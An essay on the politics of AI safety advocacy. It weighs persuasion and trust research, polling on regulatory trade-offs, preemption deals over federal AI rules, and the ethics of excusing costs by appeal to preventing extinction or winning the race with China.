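Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often makes disputes over values harder to resolve, although many people hope it will eventually settle them. The world is complicated enough that different fields can each produce sound evidence for a different policy. An economist might find that a new AI model makes small firms more productive, while a security researcher finds that it helps criminals break into them. Both could be right, and each side in the political dispute would have a study to cite. Sarewitz thinks people should first argue openly about their values and then use science to pursue whatever they agree on.

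The plan to bury American nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada fits this account. Early estimates suggested that rainwater would take thousands of years to seep down to the waste. In the 1990s researchers found traces of a chlorine isotope from atomic bomb tests at that depth, which implied that some water had reached it in about fifty years. Other teams later questioned the finding. The government spent billions of dollars on the site, but the research never persuaded Nevada to accept it.

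Sarewitz's pattern has exceptions. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency was considering looser limits on lead in petrol. A national health survey then showed that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. The agency changed course, and in 1985 it ordered a cut of about 90 per cent. The evidence was unusually clear, and nobody disputed that children should be protected from lead poisoning. Sarewitz's order of events can also be hard to follow in practice, because people often don't know how much they care about wrongful rejections until they see how many there will be.

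Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has worked with Sarewitz, explains the difference in *The Honest Broker* (2007) by comparing a tornado with abortion. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast will largely settle what they do. In a debate about abortion, people want different things, and no amount of medical research will make them agree. A release test involves both situations. Nearly everyone wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they will still disagree about how much risk to accept.

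Pielke warns against experts who present a preference as if it followed from their findings. A tester who calls a model "unsafe to release" does this, even if the measurements were careful. Pielke would rather experts set out several options with the likely results of each. For the bank's loans, this would mean publishing the number of mistakes at every plausible cut-off and letting someone who answers to the applicants choose the cut-off.

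## Whether advocates gain or lose by admitting trade-offs

Pielke's advice suits an expert who doesn't mind which cut-off the bank chooses. Advocates, however, want a particular rule to become law, and they may fear that opponents will use a frank account of its costs in their advertising. Suppose a release test would cost developers $300 million a year and delay some new products. If an advocate says so in a speech, voters may like the test a little less but be more willing to believe the advocate next time. A company that hears an advocate acknowledge its complaint may also decide that it can negotiate with the other side.

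Admitting a trade-off can therefore reduce agreement with an advocate's position while increasing trust in the advocate or making a deal easier to reach. Petropoulos recommends admitting trade-offs mainly to make deals easier, whereas most research on the subject is about agreement.

### Agreement with the proposal

A two-sided message mentions arguments or costs that count against its own position, while a one-sided message leaves them out. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of experiments comparing the two. Across 42 studies, messages that raised an objection and tried to refute it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages (average correlation 0.08). Across 65 studies, messages that raised an objection and left it unanswered were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages (average correlation −0.05). O'Keefe repeated both figures in *Persuasive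 Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), a paper on whether arguing responsibly puts a speaker at a disadvantage.

Both effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 would correspond to 54 per cent of people agreeing with the speaker after hearing the rebuttal, compared with 46 per cent after hearing the one-sided message. A correlation of −0.05 would correspond to about 47.5 per cent agreeing after hearing an unanswered objection and 52.5 per cent after hearing none. Differences of this size could decide a close vote, but an advocate can't count on getting them.

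In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) pooled all 107 comparisons, covering 20,111 people, and found an average difference of almost exactly zero. They also estimated that the result of a single new study would probably fall between −0.28 and 0.27. On the scale above, either kind of message could plausibly beat the other by more than 25 percentage points. Two-sided messages are typical in this respect. For 28 of the 30 choices about content and style that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the range included both gains and losses.

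O'Keefe's distinction also creates a problem for advocates who want to admit a real cost. A message refutes an objection only if it attacks the objection itself. An advocate could refute the claim that a release test would burden every start-up by pointing out that a compute threshold would exempt most of them. But if the test really would cost $300 million a year, the advocate can only argue that it is worth the money. That argument leaves the objection standing, so it resembles the messages that lost a little support. Outside consumer advertising, raising an objection made speakers more credible only if they refuted it.

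But most of these experiments, unlike political campaigns, had no opponent. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an experiment in which students heard a recording arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. Some heard only the supporting arguments and others heard arguments on both sides. The two versions worked about equally well on students who heard nothing further. When students then heard a second recording that argued the opposite, most of those who had first heard both sides still held the view from the first recording, and hardly any of the others did. Advocates of AI rules can expect opposition, since the industry's super PACs have plenty of money for advertisements about cost. If voters are going to hear about the $300 million anyway, an advocate who leaves it out only delays that briefly.

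Being specific about what a proposal asks for is a simpler kind of openness, and it has better support. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that across 18 studies, speakers who spelled out exactly what they wanted people to do or accept were more persuasive than speakers who put it in general terms, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Advocates sometimes keep a proposal vague so that nobody can attack the details, but this evidence suggests that vagueness makes them less persuasive. The finding also fits the dial tests by Engagious, in which conservatives liked an emergency off switch much better than "more regulation".

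Hardly anyone has tested two-sided messages on AI rules directly, so advocates are relying on results from studies of toothbrushing and condoms. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about different harms, and Engagious changed the examples and their order. Neither compared an appeal that admitted the cost of a rule with one that didn't. Such a test would be cheap to run. Researchers could give several groups the same case for a release test, mention the $300 million to one group, mention it to another along with a reason to accept it, and then show every group a reply from an industry spokesman.

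### Trust in the speaker

Health officials faced a more serious version of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wanted people to accept vaccines quickly, but the vaccines had some rare but serious side effects. Some researchers urged officials to tell the public everything, even if fewer people then got vaccinated, arguing that secrecy would feed conspiracy theories and damage trust.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, a preregistered study of more than 13,000 people in representative samples from the United States and Denmark. Some participants read vague statements about a vaccine, while others read open statements that disclosed either good features or bad ones.

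Openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it, but it increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and left people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, calls the hesitancy that follows honest bad news "reason-based". He argues that officials can still argue with people who have a reason for hesitating, and may persuade them that vaccination is advisable anyway, which is much harder with people who suspect a cover-up.

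Even if candour reduces support now but builds trust for later, a health authority is better placed to use that trust than an AI safety group. The authority speaks to the same people for decades and will need them to accept the next vaccine. Most voters couldn't name an AI safety group and may hear from one only once, so the group may never benefit from being found honest.

Unlike the public, legislators and their staff deal with the same few groups on every AI bill and can check what each group told them. If a group says a rule will cost nothing and companies later show that it cost them money, that group will have trouble getting legislators to listen on the next bill. The trust result therefore probably applies better to lobbying a congressional office than to advertising on television, although Petersen and colleagues tested ordinary citizens, not officials.

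The loss of support may carry over less well to AI regulation. A vaccine's side effects could harm the reader's own body, whereas the direct costs of a release test would fall mainly on a few large companies, and many voters might not mind that. They would probably mind more if the advocate added that the test could make a diagnostic tool reach their hospital a year late.

Other studies suggest that the gain in trust is small. In April 2021, researchers asked British adults to rate two messages about COVID-19 vaccines, one persuasive and one that presented the evidence in a balanced way. According to a summary from the Harvard School of Public Health, people found the balanced message no less trustworthy overall, and those who felt neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted it slightly more than the persuasive one. The researchers got similar results with messages about nuclear power,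 which is a closer match for AI because society has to decide together how much of the risk to accept. Balance might therefore help an advocate who needs to win over sceptics, but it would do little for one who mostly addresses people who already agree.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 per cent of that group felt that the statements had left out key information. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who already distrusted the vaccines may have found fault with the statements afterwards.

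Advocates also have to decide how much doubt to admit. Stedtnitz et al. tested the effect of admitting uncertainty on 2,165 people in December 2020. They told some participants how safe and effective a hypothetical vaccine was and gave others the same figures with a margin of uncertainty. Admitting the uncertainty did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. When the researchers then said the vaccine had done worse than expected, though still within the stated margin, the people who had heard about the margin kept more of their confidence in the vaccine.

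This may be the most useful of the vaccine findings for a release test, because such tests are still unreliable. A supporter who promises that the test will catch dangerous models will look foolish the first time it misses one. It would be safer to say that the test will catch some of them and that researchers don't yet know how many. It would also be safer to predict a cost between $200 million and $500 million than a single figure of $300 million, because the range is less likely to be wrong.

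None of this settles whether advocates have a moral duty to be honest even when it loses them votes.

### Polls that mention a cost

Advocates often cite polls in which large majorities want AI rules. Many of these polls don't mention any trade-off, so they measure support without presenting the other side's argument. A 2025 Gallup poll did include a trade-off. It asked Americans to choose between keeping "rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

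A Politico poll in September 2026 covered a different trade-off, between reducing AI's risks and staying ahead of other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's report that 63 per cent of respondents saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. Even so, respondents were split on whether it was "acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk, and many, especially Trump voters, wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China.

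The two results could differ without any change in public opinion. Suppose 45 per cent of people want safety rules whatever they cost, 35 per cent want them unless they let another country get ahead, and 20 per cent don't want them. If a poll mentioned only slower development, 80 per cent would support the rules, but if it mentioned falling behind, 45 per cent would support them and 55 per cent would oppose them. Slower development doesn't seem to hurt anyone in particular, and many people already think AI is moving too fast, whereas falling behind means that a rival gains from the delay.

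Other differences between the polls may matter. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, and some people may have chosen the rules because they wanted companies to protect their personal data. It also referred to losing rules that respondents might assume already existed, and people tend to dislike losing things. The polls were also more than a year apart. To measure how much mentioning a rival changes opinion, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

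Neither question specified who would be worse off. "Slower" could mean that a chatbot improves in June instead of March, or that a cancer patient waits another year for a drug. A pollster would probably find less support for the rules after spelling out the second possibility, and more after describing a specific AI disaster.

Even sincere support may not count for much with politicians. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for a new group founded by Alex Bores, an AI safety supporter who had lost a race for Congress in New York. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. A senator who ignored them would be ignoring a view that most people hold weakly. For the same reason, an industry advertisement about China might change quite a few minds.

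An advocate who relies on Gallup's 80 per cent should therefore expect to lose some of that support once opponents mention China, even if the advocate says nothing about it. It is better to have an answer ready, and that answer depends on whether a release test would make the United States fall behind.

### Whether the trade-off is real

Some supporters of AI rules reject the objection that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If they are right, they can refute the objection instead of conceding it, which worked slightly better in the experiments that O'Keefe reviewed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the most detailed case against this belief, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The belief makes sense only if a lead gained through speed would last, if rules slow developers down enough to matter, and if winning the race would protect a country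 more than hasty deployment would endanger it.

Abiri doubts that any lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by only 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If rivals catch up within months, a few months of extra speed gives no permanent advantage. A supporter of the race could find the same figures worrying, though, because a delay of a few months would erase a lead of a few months. Even a small lead could also matter a great deal if models help to build their successors, since whoever is ahead might then pull further away.

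Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards soon hands its adversaries the same capabilities, including help with hacking and biological weapons. This is a good reason to test models before release, but it is less persuasive for models that a company keeps to itself, since adversaries would have to steal those.

Abiri's evidence on delay is more interesting because it covers ordinary regulation and not only the AI race. A British financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision, which cut their average authorisation time by 40 per cent. Firms that joined the scheme also raised about 15 per cent more money. China requires security assessments before companies release certain AI models to the public, and most leading Chinese models cleared them within weeks once the paperwork was standard. These examples show that oversight doesn't always slow companies down.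 But Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. This supports Abiri's point that China regulates AI too, but six months is also a long delay for a chatbot.

Drug approval looks like Abiri's best example. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022, while approvals rose, so a thorough review evidently doesn't have to take two years.

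Faster drug reviews still involved trade-offs. Under the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which uses them to hire reviewers and in return promises to finish most reviews by a deadline. The deadlines may also have put patients at risk. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, although the FDA disputed their analysis. Regulators could probably speed up a release test for AI models in the same way, but they would need a budget and would have to resist the temptation to pass a doubtful model just to meet the deadline.

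California's rules on electric cars are a similar case. Abiri credits them with helping to create Tesla, now one of the world's most valuable companies. But part of Tesla's early income came from selling regulatory credits to other carmakers that hadn't built enough electric cars. The state may well have come out ahead, but the trade-off was real for the carmakers that bought the credits.

Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis to curb risk-taking on Wall Street. Abiri cites an estimate that it raised banking costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Abiri concludes that how a government regulates matters much more than whether it does. This is persuasive advice for someone drafting a law, but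 it offers less to a small bank, which has to comply with the law that Congress passed.

Shortly before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who runs a research centre on AI risks, made the broader claim in TIME that governments can have AI progress, safety and democratic participation without having to choose among them. They would fund useful applications and safety research, put AI under democratic oversight, and let only certified labs train the next generation of general-purpose models. They would also make the large company that built a model responsible for making it safe, rather than the three-person start-up that uses it.

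The plan may be sensible, but each part of it has losers. A lab that failed to get its certificate couldn't train a new model. Researchers might lose the ability to download and study the most powerful models, because Bengio and Privitera think it can make sense to limit open release when a model could help someone engineer a virus. The large companies would pay for the safety work. Bengio and Privitera could fairly answer that society as a whole gains from all three, but this is the Kaldor–Hicks test again, which allows some people to end up worse off.

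An advocate who says that safety and progress don't conflict may be right about the country but wrong about a company in the audience, which will certainly point this out. The advocate could more accurately say that a well-designed test needn't make the country fall behind but would cost a few developers money. The advocate would then be refuting the exaggerated version of the objection while conceding the part that is true.

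### A deal with opponents

Admitting a trade-off matters most in a negotiation, because people can't trade until they know what each side is worried about. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act worked as a bargain because drug companies cared more about speed than about fees, and the FDA could promise speed if it got the staff it needed. Negotiators often miss chances to agree. In a 1996 review of 32 bargaining experiments, Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec found that people failed about half the time to notice issues on which both sides wanted the same thing.

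Candour can also weaken an advocate's negotiating position. An advocate who announces that they would accept a two-month limit on testing is unlikely to get four months. A sensible compromise is to be open about a rule's drawbacks but less open about the concessions one would make to reduce them.

In mid-2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It proposed a large trade, offering federal rules for frontier models in exchange for preemption. According to Leicht, it would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on testing AI models. Anyone could read the draft and see what each side would gain and give up.

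Prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the deal, publicly calling preemption unacceptable and treating its inclusion as proof that the industry had captured the bill. Leicht thinks they had two tactical reasons. They expected a better deal later, because states were passing laws and voters were paying more attention to AI. They had also committed themselves to their alliance with unions and child-safety campaigners, who had little to gain from rules on frontier models.

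Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and left out the draft's safety gains. Research on persuasion gives little reason to think that this entirely one-sided message worked worse on voters than a balanced one would have. But other legislators were also watching, and some of them knew what the draft contained.

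Leicht, who admits liking the draft, finds neither judgement unreasonable and thinks the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. Leicht worries more that the advertisements will silence politicians who care about dangerous models but disagree with the safety groups on copyright or economic policy.

Leicht attributes the outcome to a lack of variety. A handful of groups dominate safety advocacy in Washington, and when they commit to one alliance, nobody is left to explore a different deal. Leicht therefore wants the AI company employees who are about to become rich to fund many separate organisations with different allies, even if these sometimes fight each other. Some could then accept a trade that others had to refuse. The danger is that a company that wanted a weak law would need the endorsement of only one group with "safety" in its name, and could then tell Congress that safety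 advocates were satisfied.

Whether the groups were right to refuse depends partly on what they could expect later. Under the demanding test Salib (2025) proposes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, it makes sense to reject a bill only if one can describe a better version and has reason to believe that legislators will offer it. Salib was criticising writers who had opposed state safety bills in California and New York because they hoped for a better federal law. Salib argues that every way of drafting a law involves trade-offs, so critics can always find a fault. For example, vague terms give companies flexibility but leave them uncertain, and any fine hurts a small firm more than a large one.

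The safety groups easily pass the first part of this test, since they wanted federal rules that left stronger state laws in place. They were also partly right about what legislators would offer, since the main bills before Congress by December left those laws in place. But a bill that would do half as much good is the better choice if it is more than twice as likely to pass. A draft that gave the industry something it wanted may have had a better chance than one that didn't, though nobody can know how much better. If Leicht is right that the draft had almost no chance, the groups lost little by refusing it apart from the goodwill of people like Trahan.

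Anthropic tried to arrange a trade in private. Its leaked draft bill would also have overridden some state laws, in return for fairly weak safety rules. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence. Safety advocates objected strongly. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

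Both drafts offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, and safety groups attacked both, so openness evidently didn't protect Trahan and Obernolte from criticism. Still, they could defend their draft as a proposal they had published for comment, while Anthropic had to explain terms that its critics had already described publicly. The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic's draft was weaker and came from a company that the law would regulate. It would probably have met suspicion even if Anthropic had published it on the first day.

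Petropoulos would say that advocates should find out who loses from a proposal and offer them something. The Great American AI Act offered something in return for preemption, but mainly to people who worry about frontier models. Many who stood to lose state protections worried about other issues, such as automated hiring or children's use of chatbots. Trahan and Obernolte might have done better to leave state laws on those subjects alone. Even that might not have been enough, since the compromise that Cruz and Blackburn negotiated in 2025 had an exception for child safety and still collapsed.

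## When a good end is used to excuse the costs

An advocate can admit all of a rule's downsides and still refuse to change it. Petropoulos expects people who ignore politics to do this, because a good enough end seems to excuse any downside. The temptation is strong for AI safety advocates, since many of them are trying to keep everyone on Earth alive.

### Eight million expected lives

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a rule that lowers the chance of AI killing them all by 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.001). American transport officials value a life saved at about $13 million when they assess a safety rule. At that value, 8 million lives are worth $104 trillion, which is close to what the world produces in a year. Spending $300 million on testing models looks trivial by comparison, as does delaying a cancer drug by a year or causing every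 AI start-up in Europe to fail.

If the 0.1 points were real, a government that refused to spend $300 million would be making a terrible mistake, but nobody has measured them, and people who estimate such figures are mostly guessing. In 2023 a commenter replying to Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* put the chance of doom at 35 per cent, falling to 25 per cent if an executive order paused the training of larger models and to 5 per cent if Congress created a good regulatory agency. If doom means that everyone dies, then by these estimates the pause would save 800 million expected lives and the agency 2.4 billion.

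The commenter called these numbers "not well considered" and warned that a good agency would account for only part of the fall from 35 to 5 per cent, because a country that managed to create one would probably be doing other sensible things too.

A rule can also backfire. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 0.15 percentage points, perhaps because research moves to a country with no rules. The expected gain is 4.8 million lives (0.6 × 8 million) and the expected loss is also 4.8 million (0.4 × 12 million). An advocate who overlooked the second possibility would claim that the rule saves millions of lives, when its expected net effect is zero.

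Like any cost-benefit total, the 8 million also hides who pays, including patients who never agreed to wait longer for a drug.

Finally, the argument sets no limit on the number of rules. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, ten rules that each remove 0.1 percentage points bring it down to 4 per cent. The argument then supports an eleventh rule of the same kind as strongly as it supported the first, although people already bear the burden of ten others. Comparing rules with each other, instead of with doing nothing, helps a little. If a cheap test and an expensive one might both lower the risk by about 0.1 points, and nobody can tell which does more, the good end is no reason to choose the expensive one.

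An economist working out of public view and a public campaigner could both make all these mistakes, but the campaigner is at least more likely to face an opponent who wants to check the numbers.

### Seeking power for a good end

If preventing extinction excuses almost any harm, it also seems to excuse gathering the power to prevent it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, favour job applicants who share their worries, and try to keep some research and models out of public hands.

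Ngo doesn't call this selfish, or even necessarily mistaken, since nobody gets much done without some power. But outsiders can't see motives. Whether a group wants a licensing agency to save humanity or to control an industry, it will lobby for the same agency and offer to help staff it. People therefore judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo considers this habit useful because people often use arguments as excuses.

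It also produces a backlash. Ngo's examples include attacks on billionaire donors, conspiratorial press coverage, demands from AI ethics advocates to know whose values AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement built around open-source models. Ngo expects the fights to get harder as more people realise that control over AI is valuable, because some of them will be extremely good at winning power struggles.

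Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members focus more on results, feel more urgency and come from a narrower elite. This is plausible, but Ngo doesn't measure it, and trade unions also raise money, lobby and recruit. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and AI companies seek far more power than any advocacy group. Ngo concedes that companies also seek power, but says the public already expects it of them.

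Ngo proposes two remedies, legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy means informing the public and building safeguards against anyone gaining too much power, including the people who design the safeguards. Competence means caring less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they could respond sensibly in a confusing crisis. On this view, a capable sceptic of AI risk may run a testing agency better than a committed believer who panics.

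In a later addition, Ngo warns against believing that it is your job to *ensure* a good outcome. Someone who believes this will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and will become more worried and more controlling when those people resist. Ngo would rather have advocates make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates. That is good advice for people who expect cooperation, but it won't satisfy those who think the world will respond too late.

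A reviewer who later returned to Ngo's essay scored it zero but didn't dispute its facts. The reviewer thinks Ngo badly underrated polarisation, because American voters are so thoroughly sorted into two parties that any prominent issue will divide them unless the country changes how it votes. On this view, advocates have to choose between getting enough attention to pass a law and avoiding a partisan split, however legitimately they behave. The score seems harsh, because a group that has lost officials' trust will struggle whichever option it chooses.

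### The warning from environmentalism

People with a good cause can also damage the cause itself. Ngo (2025) used environmentalism as the main example in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk on how AI safety should operate now that it influences governments. Ngo claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that the environmental review law they won became the biggest obstacle to clean energy in America. Ngo asked listeners to treat these claims as about 80 per cent as strong as they sounded.

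The nuclear claim should be discounted even further. One reader replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors but still emits a little over half as much carbon dioxide per person as Germany, because cars, boilers and factories burn fuel too. Reactors also faced obstacles besides protesters. American utilities began cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987, and safety rules for only part of it.

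Germany is a better example for Ngo's argument. Its anti-nuclear movement was among the strongest in the world, and the government sped up the closure of the country's reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Campaigners who wanted to protect people from the dangers of nuclear power had helped expose them to more air pollution.

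The claim about environmental review is also partly right. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has made federal agencies study the effects of a project before they build, fund or permit it. Full studies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House office that oversees them. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found that opponents challenged nearly two-thirds of the solar projects that went through a full study in that period in court. But most wind and solar farms never need a full study. David Adelman, a law professor, estimated that under 5 per cent of those built from 2010 to 2021 did. Many developers wait longer for a connection to the grid, so it is hard to defend calling environmental review the "biggest obstacle".

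Still, a law Congress passed to protect the environment now delays some projects that would protect it. A release test for AI models could backfire in a similar way. A large developer might lobby for slow, expensive tests because its smaller rivals couldn't afford them, or a company might have to wait months for permission to replace a dangerous model with a safer version. Ngo wants people in the movement to cultivate better character to guard against such mistakes. Another reader objected that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, and that environmentalists lacked particular virtues, not virtue in general.

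In a hostile essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that AI safety advocacy has already backfired. He says advocates inspired some people to try to build superhuman AI by telling them it was possible and immensely powerful. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at a safety organisation's event, and in 2017 the safety-minded charity Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Landau-Taylor expects governments to react to the same warnings by developing AI for their armed forces.

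Landau-Taylor recalls warning two leading advocates in 2013 that their campaign might speed up the research they feared. Both already knew the argument and agreed with it, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. If the recollection is fair, they relied on the importance of their goal instead of estimating the campaign's effects. In an online reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a defender of the safety-minded labs argues that without them, Google, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field under executives who dismissed the risk, though this can't be tested.

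### Trading away other people's privacy

Petropoulos wants advocates to be open about trade-offs, but the offer to weaken privacy law in return for safety rules uses safety to excuse the harm to privacy. Petropoulos notes that governments have weakened privacy for years "in the name of 'safety' from terrorists", and sees no reason why the same argument shouldn't work for AI.

US counterterrorism is a poor precedent for using a good end to excuse costs. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Preventing terrorism was a good end, and it excused this loss of privacy for more than a decade, but the programme achieved very little. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it couldn't find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which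 the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

Parts of the offer have a better justification. Petropoulos points out that safety auditors need to know what data went into a model. Deleting personal details in batches, say every three months, would also harm users less if companies had to keep those details out of the model's answers until then. But letting companies keep everyone's data for longer gives them something they want without making any model safer.

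The burden would fall on users and on people who have never used a chatbot but whose names and medical histories appear in one's training text. Those non-users would share in any added safety, so the deal might leave them better off, but most would never hear of it. Advocates could at least invite privacy groups to the negotiation to find out whether anyone who speaks for users thinks the deal is fair.

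Offering companies looser privacy rules may also give them little reason to accept a safety rule, because they might get the looser rules anyway. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of Europe's privacy law for companies that train AI.

### Politicians who excuse means by ends

Petropoulos made the privacy offer in a public argument for bargaining, so openness alone can't prevent the problem. The German sociologist Max Weber discussed this kind of excuse in *Politics as Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in January 1919, a few months after a revolution had overthrown the German monarchy. Revolutionaries said that their use of force differed from the old regime's because their intentions were noble. Weber answered that their opponents also claimed noble intentions, with complete sincerity. If both sides can give the same excuse, it doesn't show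 which of them is right to use force.

Weber distinguished two ways of thinking about right and wrong in politics. People who follow an ethic of ultimate ends do what they believe is right and leave the results to God or fate. If things turn out badly, they blame the world or other people's stupidity. People who follow an ethic of responsibility answer for the results they could have foreseen, and they assume that others will behave with the usual human failings.

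An advocate who relies on the 8 million lives seems to follow the ethic of responsibility, since the figure is about results. But an advocate who counts only the intended results, and blames hostile companies or foolish politicians when the rule backfires, is closer to the ethic of ultimate ends. A responsible advocate would include in the estimate the loopholes companies will look for and the ways politicians will dilute the bill. Even then, Weber thought that no one could use a system of ethics to determine exactly when a good end justifies dangerous means.

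In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer asks what a politician owes after doing wrong for a good end. He imagines a good candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters should want the deal to go through, but should also want a candidate who hates making it and knows afterwards that it was wrong. He calls this having "dirty hands", a phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

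Utilitarians, who judge an act by its overall effect on people's welfare, reply that if the deal was the right choice, the candidate has nothing to be guilty about. Walzer's answer matters for AI rules because it holds people responsible for the harm their decision causes, even when the decision was right. An advocate who gave up users' privacy to win a release test might have done the right thing and still owe those users an explanation or some form of repair. The weakness is that guilt is easy to fake, and a politician can look pained after every deal without making amends for any of them. Walzer would like wrongdoers to face some penalty but admits that usually nobody is there to impose it.

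Advocates might answer that a threat of extinction suspends the normal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts that Walzer later took up this kind of claim in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), calling it "supreme emergency". He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it faced defeat by the Nazis with few allies. But Britain continued the bombing until 1945, and most of the civilians it killed died after the danger of defeat had passed. Walzer also required the danger to be both terrible and close, and people who fear AI disagree by decades about how close it is.

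### The race with China as an excuse

Accelerationists and other opponents of AI rules use competition with China as an equally flexible excuse. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's warning that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". It also quotes J.D. Vance's reply when asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

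Suppose dropping a safety rule lowers the chance of that outcome by 0.1 percentage points. The United States has about 340 million people, so this spares 340,000 of them in expectation, which would excuse a lot of pollution, unemployment and fraud. The estimate is no more certain than the one about extinction. The policy could also backfire, since a company that skips security rules is easier to steal from, and a thief could give the model to China.

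The harms again fall partly on people who never agreed to them. People who live beside a data centre's gas turbines breathe the exhaust whoever wins the race. An accident with an advanced model could kill people in Brazil or Kenya, who cannot vote in either of the countries racing. The race also has no obvious stopping point, because a government can always want a longer lead.

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The fear of Soviet power was reasonable, but it persisted after the evidence people had used to justify the build-up turned out to be wrong.

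The worry about China is still reasonable, because a government that could use advanced AI to break into its rivals' power grids would be dangerous. But anyone who asks safety advocates for a careful estimate of the extinction risk should expect an equally careful estimate from people who want to drop a rule because of China.

### Silence as a means

Safety advocates argue most fiercely among themselves about a less obvious harm, the loss of candour. Many believe that AI could kill everyone but talk to politicians about more familiar dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. They do this to keep the influence they think they need.

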